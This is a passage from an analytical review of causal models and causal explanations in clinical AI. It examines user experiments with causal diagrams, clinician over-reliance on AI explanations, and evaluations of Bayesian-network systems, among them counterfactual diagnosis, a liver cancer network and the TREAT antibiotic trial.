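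Developers can sometimes weaken the assumptions and report a range of possible effects. Zhang and colleagues do this for hospitals that have tested one predictive model in a trial and want to know how a newer one would affect patients. One of their assumptions is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. If patients in the old trial did better with a model that was wrong about them than with one that was right, the assumption is false. Zhang and colleagues stress that passing this test does not prove the assumption true. If the range includes both benefit and harm, hospitals cannot tell from the old trial whether to adopt the new model.

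## Whether people understand causal explanations and decide better with them

A correct treatment estimate helps a patient only if the person who sees it makes a better decision. Many studies instead measure, for example, whether people like an explanation, trust it or think they understand it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists typical questions, including "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and "Was the AI system misleading or clear?" A clinician could answer both favourably after reading a clear explanation of a wrong prediction.

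Some experiments have measured how well people decide with causal diagrams, but most of the participants were lay people answering questions about everyday life.

### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 US residents to advise a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The choices were to take a half-hour walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid going out with friends or watch less television. The right answer was the diet, because it affects weight most directly. Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 80.1% of those who also saw a small causal diagram of what affects weight. Among those who were given the same information in writing, 82.7% chose it.

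The diagram linked avoiding friends to weight indirectly, and 4.4% of the people who saw it advised Jane to avoid friends, compared with 0.9% of those who had no extra information. People were poor judges of whether the diagram had helped them. Those who called it helpful answered correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second experiment concerned Bob, who has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes and is meeting friends at a burger restaurant. The best advice was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, which covers both diet and exercise. Zheng and colleagues later repeated both questions with new participants.

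| Question and participants | Correct without a diagram | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's diabetes, people without type 2 diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, people without diabetes, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information can help people who are new to a subject and hinder people who have experience with it. The benefit to newcomers is fairly well established for Bob's question. The figures for people with diabetes come from only 23 participants, and the drop was not statistically significant.

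Participants in another experiment answered a question about preventing diabetes. All seven people with type 2 diabetes who had no extra information answered correctly, but only five of the 12 who saw a causal diagram or text did. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although Zheng and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. This time, causal information did not help people without diabetes either (66.1% answered correctly with it and 68.9% without), so its benefit to them may depend on the question.

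The participants could read causal diagrams. With a diagram, they correctly answered 81% of questions about invented factories, robots and aliens, and 65% of questions about diabetes and retirement savings. Zheng and colleagues infer that people have trouble combining a diagram with what they already know, but the questions about invented scenarios may have been easier.

Diagrams also affected confidence. The share of people who were very confident in their answer rose from 42% to 69% on Bob's question, where the diagram helped, and fell from 83% to 70% on Jane's, where it did harm.

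### How much of the graph to show

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, suspected that the earlier diagrams had contained more than people needed. They took a simplified version of a UK government map of the causes of obesity and wrote several questions about weight. One group saw the whole diagram with every question, another saw only the part relevant to each question, and the rest saw no diagram. People who saw only the relevant part chose the target answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% for those who saw the whole diagram and 68.3% for those who saw none.

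The pattern was similar for 12 other topics, including mental health, Covid-19 and buying a house. Accuracy was 72.5% with small diagrams, 60.4% with large ones and 59.0% with none. In a later experiment, adding just two variables to the small diagrams reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 63.3%. But people did better with large diagrams when they were shown which paths were relevant. When Kleinberg and Marsh coloured those paths orange, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 65.1% for the same diagrams without the colour.

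These gains probably overstate what a hospital could expect. Kleinberg and Marsh knew the target answer when they decided what to show, so a small diagram nearly revealed it. A decision support system has to identify which causes matter for a particular patient, and it may highlight the wrong ones.

A small diagram can also steer people towards a less direct solution. In one question, Daniel wants to lose weight and spends his weekends watching television and cooking. Without a diagram, 96% of people told him to add vegetables to his recipes and 1% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. Of those who saw a small diagram in which food advertising affects diet and diet affects weight, 44% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh do not count either answer as wrong, but they note that acting on the direct cause is more likely to work when the links in a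 chain sometimes fail.

Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, found that accuracy declined gradually as diagrams gained variables. Their 598 participants were right 76% of the time with two variables, 73% with seven and 70% with eleven. In another experiment, people were right more often when the diagram included a feedback loop, which a causal graph cannot have, than when it did not (74% against 69%).

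The same researchers reviewed 234 papers on causal discovery from five major AI conferences. None of the papers tested whether people could use the resulting graphs. Most evaluated algorithms only by how accurately they recovered the true causal links. An algorithm that finds more of these links scores better, even if people make slightly worse decisions with the larger graph.

The size of causal graphs in health research creates a problem for the transparency argument. The large diagrams for Kleinberg and Marsh's 12 topics had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows, and they did not improve decisions. The graphs in Tennant and colleagues' review of health research averaged 12 variables and 29 arrows. Anyone checking such a graph for a missing confounder has to see all of it, but a doctor choosing a treatment may do better with a small part.

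A hospital could have specialists check the whole graph before it installs the system, and then show doctors only the part relevant to each patient. Doctors would then rely on the specialists' judgement, much as they rely on other people's tests when they use a black box.

Letting users choose how much to see is only a partial solution. Kleinberg and Marsh gave 800 people this choice for each question. Participants' accuracy was 80.2% when they chose the small diagram (42% of the time) and 64.6% when they chose no diagram (21% of the time). Because people chose for themselves, the diagrams may not account for the whole difference. More confident participants did slightly worse overall, so people who feel they don't need a diagram may still need one.

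### What people already believe

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) investigated why people have trouble with familiar topics by asking 337 US residents to explain their decisions. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% with a text and 50.1% with a diagram. The explanations are more informative than this overall drop, which is not surprising because causal information had already worsened people's answers on two of the four questions.

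Many participants considered things the diagram didn't show, such as side effects or which change would be easiest to keep up. One thought dieting was harder than exercising, while another called a healthy diet one of the easier options. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had relied entirely on the information provided did better. Among people who read a text, those whose beliefs partly matched it tended to do worse, and those who saw no match tended to do better. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that a partial match is hard because people have to reconcile two accounts. The study was exploratory, so this explanation still needs testing.

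Some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. One question asked how Robert, who has high blood pressure and whose mother has diabetes, could reduce his own risk of diabetes. The answer scored as correct was to take medication for his blood pressure, because high blood pressure puts him at risk. But a risk factor is not necessarily a cause, and someone who doubted that the medication would prevent diabetes and chose to walk more instead would have been marked wrong. Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with the researchers' answer, which usually follows from their diagram.

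Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, separated what people knew about managing type 2 diabetes from what they thought they knew. People with more actual knowledge made better decisions, but people who believed they knew more made worse ones. Simpler diagrams led to better decisions regardless of what people knew beforehand.

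A doctor has far more medical knowledge than most of these participants, but she may also have more confidence in it. We therefore cannot predict from the experiments how she would respond to a causal diagram that conflicts with her beliefs. The Australian intensive care interviews give some reason for concern. Rahman and colleagues found that seven of the 14 participants wanted explanations that fit their own mental model, and one senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". However, four participants said a plausible explanation could confirm or challenge their view. If doctors accept only diagrams that match their beliefs, a diagram will not correct a widely shared mistake, such as the belief that dopamine protected the kidneys.

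### Clinicians rating a Bayesian network

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, recruited ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each clinician looked at ten real Covid-19 cases, each with a prediction of whether the patient needed to be in hospital. For every patient, they saw a Bayesian network, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree from a tool called AraucanaXAI. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

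The Bayesian network got the lowest ratings on both questions, and SHAP got the highest. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their responses. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44% of theirs and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts he used in his thinking. He and another clinician, who both thought aloud as they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and 20 to 30 seconds on each network, and they often skipped the networks.

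This weakens the claim by Agard and colleagues that Bayesian networks match the way clinicians reason, but it is only weak evidence about causal explanations. Bergomi and colleagues did not present the network as a causal model, and they list causal models among the methods they did not test. The network also explained its own predictions, while SHAP and the tree explained those of a separate black box. Clinicians saw all three explanations side by side, which may have made the network look worse. Bergomi and colleagues add that their training, a recorded video, may not have prepared people well enough to read the network.

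The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The two clinicians who were sceptical about AI agreed 90% of the time, while the three familiar with AI agreed 70% to 80% of the time.

These figures suggest over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong, but they do not show that the explanations caused it. Nobody asked the clinicians for their own opinion before showing them the predictions and explanations. Bergomi and colleagues also showed the five correct predictions first, so the clinicians may have come to trust the system before its errors began. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline, so agreeing with the system about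 them was not necessarily a mistake.

Kyrimi's study is not much more encouraging, since explaining a Bayesian network's predictions did not increase clinicians' trust in them.

### What doctors and patients say they want

People say they like causal explanations when asked directly. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins also reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning.

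In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts rated arguments built from feature attributions as more plausible and easier to understand than arguments built from counterfactual explanations. These counterfactuals explain the model, so the ratings are not evidence of what doctors would think of a causal explanation of a patient's illness.

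Satisfaction matters because doctors may ignore a tool they dislike, and patients may want an explanation of their illness for its own sake. But it is poor evidence that an explanation improves decisions. In the first experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who found the diagram helpful did no better than people who did not.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Larger experiments have tested how other kinds of explanation affect medical decisions. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two of them. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, 623 lay people in one experiment had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students in the other had to distinguish four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The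 researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and another added a plain-language explanation written by a large language model.

The written explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI blindly. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the department of one of the study's leaders, notes that this effect is much weaker in people with clinical training but does not disappear. Doctors did not benefit from the explanations either. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and that people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation first.

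A causal explanation could have the same effect if a system put it into fluent prose. Patients can easily tell whether an explanation reads well, but they usually can't tell whether the causal links it relies on are right.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In a randomised experiment, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images, and a language model explained its diagnoses in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2% compared with working without the AI. Some of this gain may have come from seeing the AI's diagnosis rather than its reasoning.

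The results may differ because radiologists could check each step of the reasoning against an image they knew how to read. A primary care doctor may be less able to check an explanation of why a rash is a rare lymphoma. If so, an explanation helps most when the reader has the expertise to reject it when it is wrong. Neither experiment tested this directly, and they also used different AI systems and cases of different difficulty.

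Explanations can help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* looked at how members of the public interpret radiology reports. When people's own answers and the AI's were both wrong, seeing the explanation moved people towards the right answer. As advocates of transparency hope, the explanation prompted people to think again instead of accepting the AI's output.

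Whether clinicians look for errors also depends on where they work. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) found that the Dutch clinicians they studied largely left trust and accountability to institutions and reported little legal or organisational support for responding to errors. A doctor in that position might notice an error in a graph but not know whom to tell.

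### How to test the causal part

The experiments with causal diagrams did not study clinicians making medical decisions, and those that did include clinicians did not isolate the effect of causal content. A better experiment would give clinicians the same patients and treatment advice and vary only the explanation.

Suppose a system advises giving a drug to a severely ill patient because it would lower the risk of death from 50% to 40%, as in the 1,000-patient example. Researchers could randomly assign each clinician to one of four displays.

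| Display | What comparing it with the row above would show |
|---|---|
| An ordinary risk score | |
| The risk with and without the drug | Whether a treatment estimate helps |
| The same risks, with a list of the main findings | Whether an explanation of any kind helps |
| The same risks and findings, arranged as causes and effects | Whether causal content helps |

The last two displays should be equally long and equally well designed. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from the layout, as may have happened when Bergomi and colleagues compared a network with a simple chart.

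Some of the advice should be wrong in a way that the causal display could reveal. For example, the graph might have an arrow from severity to treatment even though, according to the case notes, staff first assessed severity the day after treatment. In that case, the drug would do more harm than good. A clinician who understood the graph could spot the conflict and reject the advice, but one who only found the graph reassuring would accept it.

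The researchers should record each decision before and after the clinician sees the advice, to show whether the display improved or worsened it. They should test understanding separately, for instance by asking clinicians whether a drug that raises blood pressure would make sepsis less likely. Ratings of trust and satisfaction would be useful only alongside these results.

Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Detecting an increase in correct decisions from 70% to 80% takes about 290 independent answers per display, or about 1,160 for four displays, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the effect. In practice the experiment would need more because answers from the same clinician tend to be alike, but Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 answers from practising radiologists.

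## How causal models have performed in clinical studies

Unlike the experiment just described, most clinical studies of causal models compare a complete system with doctors or with another model, and they usually measure accuracy. Two of the teams discussed below also tested how clinicians responded to explanations. In Pavia, clinicians rated a Bayesian network below the alternatives, and in London, an explanation did not increase clinicians' trust. The other studies mainly report results on predictions, treatment or costs, so there is more evidence about whether causal models give good answers than about transparency.

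A causal model's good result may also come from better data, or from advice that a non-causal model would have given too. Only a comparison that changes just the causal part can rule out these explanations.

### Accuracy on past records

During the pandemic, doctors at the San Matteo hospital in Pavia had to decide which Covid-19 patients to admit and which to treat at home. *Bayesian Networks in the Management of Hospital Admissions* (2024) compares two models that predict this decision, a Bayesian network and a random forest, which is a black box that combines many decision trees. Experts drew the core of the network's graph, with arrows from age, gender and breathing difficulties to the decision, and an algorithm added the other variables.

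Both models were trained on data from about 600 patients in the first wave. On another 66 patients, the Bayesian network did better by around five percentage points, a difference in accuracy of about three patients. On 462 patients from the third wave, the random forest did slightly better. Neither difference in error rates was statistically significant. The results are evidence against the common belief that a readable model must be much less accurate, though they do not prove that the two models perform equally well.

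The researchers used the graph only to predict and left causal relationships for future work, so the results are not evidence for causal structure. The experts' core graph also did badly by itself, identifying 85% of the patients admitted to the hospital but only about 20% of those sent home.

The network is also less transparent than it looks. Five of its 24 inputs are scores that a deep neural network calculated from chest X-rays for features such as lung opacity. A doctor can see that lung opacity matters but not how the neural network calculated the score. The article describes some of these scores as depending directly on the admission decision. If the graph's arrows run from the decision to the scores, the graph cannot be causal, because the decision did not change what was already on the X-ray.

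As in the study of clinicians' ratings, a prediction counted as an error if it differed from the hospital's decision. Both models predicted admission for a 92-year-old man with no cough or breathlessness, but the doctors sent him home. He returned a week later with worse symptoms, and they admitted him.

*Integrating probabilistic trees and causal networks for clinical and epidemiological data* (Zahoor, Liò and colleagues, 2026) made more use of causal ideas. Its system, Probabilistic Causal Fusion, runs five causal discovery algorithms and keeps an arrow between two variables if it appears in the results of at least two algorithms. The resulting graph determines the order of the variables in 100 probability trees. The trees predict outcomes and estimate the effect of changing one of the variables. The table shows the reported AUROC for each dataset.

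| What the models predicted | Data | Probabilistic Causal Fusion | Best other model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than four days in intensive care | Records from a Boston hospital | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.653 |
| Coronary heart disease within ten years | Framingham Heart Study | 0.608 | 0.594 | 0.579 |
| Diabetes | US telephone survey | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.719 |

The system predicted about as well as ordinary models, and its small lead on two datasets may not come from the graph. Each reported AUROC equals the average of the percentages of positive and negative cases that the model classified correctly, so it reflects a single cut-off between yes and no. An AUROC normally covers every possible cut-off. Zahoor and colleagues chose their system's cut-off to balance the two percentages, which would give it an advantage if the other models used a standard cut-off.

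They also tried reordering some variables to reflect clinical knowledge, for instance by placing a diagnosis after the laboratory tests that inform it, but the AUROC fell on all three datasets. For diabetes, it dropped from 0.743 to 0.692.

Accuracy would not, in any case, show whether the results of the simulated interventions were right. Zahoor and colleagues compared these results with published research, but much of that research concerns associations rather than causes. For example, setting creatinine, a substance in the blood, to a low level in the simulation raised the predicted chance of a long stay in intensive care. They consider this consistent with evidence that patients who lose muscle have low creatinine and stay longer. But if low creatinine is only a sign of muscle loss, raising it would not restore the muscle. In the diabetes data, removing heart disease lowered the predicted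 risk of diabetes. Since diabetes is a known cause of heart disease, the system may have treated an effect as a cause.

The same problem affects its advice about individual patients. For one patient with fever and low blood pressure, the system estimated a 72% chance of a long stay, which would have been 51% if the patient's temperature had been normal. Zahoor and colleagues suggest that controlling the fever earlier might have shortened the stay. But lowering the temperature would not cure an infection that was causing the fever. The researchers accept that their causal claims require data on all relevant confounders, and they propose testing the claims in experiments. They also use SHAP to explain individual predictions, so the causal graph did not remove the need for a separate explanation tool.

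### The liver cancer network

*Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine* (Wang, Bulte and Brady, 2025) compares the treatments patients received with the alternatives. It uses the records of 190 people with liver cancer in Newcastle, 160 of whom received treatment that did not strictly follow a leading guideline. Its Bayesian network has an arrow from following the guideline to the choice of treatment, and arrows from both treatment and waiting time to survival.

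Wang and colleagues examined ten of the 160 patients. For each one, the network estimated that the patient would have died sooner if the doctors had followed the guideline, and the team concludes that the doctors had made the better decision. They describe the estimates as individual, but the figures for two very different patients are almost identical.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer stage | A (early) | C (advanced) |
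| Cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) | Yes | No |
| Chemotherapy through the tumour's artery | 35 months (actual) | 31 months |
| Ablation, which destroys the tumour in place | 32 months | 32 months |
| Surgical removal | 25 months | 25 months (actual) |
| Drug treatment | 17 months | 17 months |
| Internal radiotherapy | 12 months | 12 months |
| Transplant | 11 months | 11 months |
| Supportive care only | 1 month | 1 month |

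The estimates match because the network omits cancer stage, tumour size and cirrhosis. These affect both the choice of treatment and survival, so omitting them leaves back-door paths open. Doctors usually reserve supportive care for patients too ill for anything else, which could explain the one-month figure even if the treatments work equally well.

Waiting times gave stranger results. The network's estimate of patient 1's survival would have dropped from 35 months to 8 if he had waited four months for treatment instead of three. It estimated 11 months' survival with a transplant after a wait of three or four months, but 32 months after a wait of 20. Survival and waiting time are both measured from the meeting at which doctors discussed the case, so anyone who received a transplant 20 months later had already survived that long. The team also lacked waiting times for 116 of the 190 patients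 and filled them in partly from how long each patient had survived.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot assess some combinations of patient characteristics and treatment. Doctors would rarely give only supportive care to a 40-year-old with a very small tumour and no cirrhosis, so the records contain almost no information about what would happen if they did. Internal radiotherapy was also hard to assess because few patients had received it. Both problems are failures of positivity. To avoid probabilities of zero, the team gave every combination a small artificial weight, which they admit is arbitrary and can introduce bias. The weight also allows the network to produce a figure where there are hardly any data, and a doctor who saw only the figure would not know this.

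When the team tested the network as a classifier, its AUROC was 0.64, which measures how well it predicts, not how well it compares treatments.

This case supports part of the argument for transparency, because anyone who knows about liver cancer can notice that stage is missing from such a small graph. But the team had consulted a clinician and three senior scientists, who all agreed with the structure.

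### Simulated cases

*Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) came closest to isolating the effect of causal reasoning. The study used a Bayesian network that links hundreds of diseases to their risk factors and symptoms. Ordinary diagnostic programs rank diseases by their probability given the evidence. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors instead look for the disease causing the symptoms, which may not be the most probable one.

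One example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, a lung disease, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

An invented example with chest pain as the only symptom shows how the two rankings can differ. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 elderly smokers have emphysema and, independently, 50 have angina. Angina causes chest pain in 80% of those who have it, other conditions cause it in 10% of everyone, and emphysema never causes it. Then 136 people have chest pain, of whom about 54 (40%) have emphysema and 41 (30%) have angina, so ranking by probability puts emphysema first.

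Richens and colleagues propose asking how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure the disease. They call this the expected disablement:

$$E_{\text{dis}}(D) = \sum_{s'} n(s')\,P(s' \mid e,\, do(D=\text{absent}))$$

Here $D$ is the disease, $e$ is the evidence about the patient, $s'$ is a possible set of symptoms after the cure, and $n(s')$ is the number of current symptoms that would be gone. Curing emphysema would relieve nobody's chest pain, so emphysema scores zero. Curing angina would relieve 36 of the 136 people, which gives angina a score of 0.26 and puts it first. The other five people with angina also have another cause of pain.

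A second measure, expected sufficiency, counts the symptoms that would remain if a doctor removed every other cause. In the example, 40 of the 136 would still have chest pain from angina, so angina scores 0.29 and emphysema again scores zero.

Unlike the earlier counterfactuals about individual patients, these have exact answers because the network is built on the strong assumptions that each disease causes a symptom or fails to independently of the others, and that no disease prevents a symptom.

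Richens and colleagues tested both ways of ranking on 1,671 written cases and compared the results with those of 44 doctors.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.52% |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.26% |

The counterfactual ranking placed in the top 25% of the doctors, while ranking by probability placed in the top 48%. The gain was especially large for rare diseases. Both rankings used the same network with the same probabilities, so the difference came from the ranking method rather than better data.

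This is good evidence that causal reasoning improved the diagnoses, but it does not show which part of the reasoning helped. The counterfactual measures exclude diseases that could not have caused any of the symptoms and favour diseases that explain several symptoms. The main comparison does not separate these effects. A simpler rule that excluded diseases such as emphysema and ranked the rest by probability might have achieved some of the same gain.

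The scores are out of date, since leading diagnostic systems such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO now work very differently. They also come from written cases, not from patients. Richens and colleagues call Bayesian networks interpretable, but their comparison measured diagnostic accuracy, not whether a doctor could follow or check the ranking of diagnoses.

### Use alongside clinicians

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London tested a Bayesian network with two air ambulance services in the south of England (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025, *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction*). The network predicts coagulopathy, the clotting disorder in Kyrimi's explanation study, before an injured patient reaches hospital. Between January and June 2019, 51 expert clinicians made 184 assessments of 135 patients, 26 of whom developed the disorder.

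The network's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Its predicted risks were better calibrated than the clinicians'. Marsden and colleagues also compared clinicians' predictions with and without the network's output, and report that seeing the output "showed potential for improvement".

Matching specialists at the scene of an accident is a harder test than matching another model on old records. But the study compared predictions, so it cannot show whether patients received better treatment or more of them survived. It also cannot show that causal structure helped, because it compared the network with human judgement and not with a non-causal model trained on the same data.

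The Queen Mary group has also used a network to review past decisions. Kyrimi's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Making* (2019), applies the idea to meetings where British military doctors discuss whether a soldier who died could have been saved. For instance, they might ask whether a tourniquet, a tight band that stops bleeding from a limb, would have made a difference.

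An ordinary Bayesian network could be misleading here because medics use tourniquets for heavy bleeding, so the network would treat the absence of one as evidence that the bleeding was mild. Kyrimi avoids this by deleting the arrow from bleeding to tourniquet. She then joins two copies of the network, one for what happened and one for what might have happened. The copies share everything that the tourniquet could not have changed, such as the original injuries. She illustrates the method with three invented soldiers who each lost a leg below the knee in an explosion, had no tourniquet and died.

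| Soldier | Risk of death with a tourniquet, relative to the risk without one | Risk of death with a tourniquet, relative to the average casualty |
|---|---|---|
| No head injury, died in the field | 0.14 | 2 |
| Severe head injury, died in the field | 0.22 | 13.3 |
| No head injury at first, died later in the helicopter | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Kyrimi concludes that the second soldier would probably have died even with a tourniquet because of his head injury. But the average risk of death in the field was 1.1%, so 13.3 times the average is about 15%, and according to the model he would probably have lived. A review panel that saw only the relative figure could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the missing tourniquet mattered.

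The figures for the first soldier show another problem. Twice the average risk is about 2%, so a ratio of 0.14 implies a risk of roughly 16% without a tourniquet. But he had no tourniquet and died, so a full counterfactual calculation would put that risk at 100%. The method seems to account for what his death implies about his injuries, but not for the other influences that determined whether he survived. Its answer therefore describes soldiers with similar injuries more than this particular soldier.

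The ratio of 0.97 for the third soldier probably reflects a lack of data. The part of the model that covers the helicopter was trained on 385 casualties, only six of whom died at that stage, and its predictions stayed close to the average. In the first round of testing, it gave none of the six an above-average risk. After Kyrimi fixed the average risk at the same value in every test, it gave five of them an above-average risk.

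The effect of the tourniquet is also uncertain. In the raw records, soldiers with a tourniquet died more often, but the data did not include how badly each was bleeding. Deleting an arrow does not supply this information, so it had to come from assumptions or expert judgement.

Kyrimi intended the method to support rather than replace the panel's judgement. Her three cases illustrate how it works but don't test whether it improves reviews. According to Queen Mary University of London, a journal article on the same idea followed in 2024. Researchers could test the method by giving panels real cases with and without the network's answer and comparing the accuracy and consistency of their conclusions. Accuracy would be hard to judge, for the same reasons that individual counterfactuals are uncertain.

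### Randomised trials

Doctors treating a serious infection usually have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. TREAT is a decision support system that helps them choose. It uses a causal probabilistic network (also called a causal Bayesian network) to link a patient's background and findings to the likely site of infection, the likely bacteria and the chance of survival. TREAT combines this with local data on antibiotic resistance, then weighs each drug's expected benefit against its price, its side effects and the resistance it would encourage.

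In *Improving empirical antibiotic treatment using TREAT, a computerized decision support system*, Paul, Andreassen and colleagues (2006) tested the system in Israel, Germany and Italy. They first compared its advice with what doctors had prescribed. TREAT chose an antibiotic that worked against their bacteria in laboratory tests for 70% of patients, compared with 57% for the doctors.

They then ran a cluster-randomised trial with 2,326 patients, randomly assigning whole wards instead of individual patients. On wards that used TREAT, 73% of patients received appropriate treatment, compared with 64% on the other wards. Patients on the TREAT wards also had shorter hospital stays and lower antibiotic costs, but the trial did not show that fewer of them died.

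This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on old records, and it shows that a system built on a causal network can improve treatment in ordinary hospitals. But the control wards had no decision support, so the gain could have come from the local resistance data, from weighing costs and benefits, or from prompting doctors to reconsider.

An ordinary predictive model might have done as well as TREAT's causal network, because the hardest part of the task is predicting which bacteria the patient has, and earlier research already shows which drugs work against them. Testing whether the causal network mattered would require a third group of wards using a non-causal adviser with the same resistance data. The trial's main results cover treatment, costs and patient outcomes, so they don't show whether doctors could follow TREAT's reasoning.

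Newer causal systems are not yet common in clinical care. *Causal AI in Cardiac Arrhythmia* (AbuBaha, Aldwaik and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on heart rhythm disorders, covering causal models that could help doctors choose treatments for individual patients, including simulations of a patient's own heart. It concludes that clinical use remains limited because of inconsistent data and difficulties with validation and regulation.

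One of the clearest clinical results cited comes from AI that is not described as causal. It helps doctors choose where to perform cardiac ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue that keep an abnormal rhythm going. After 12 months, 88% of patients whose doctors had used the AI were free of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, compared with 70% after the standard procedure.
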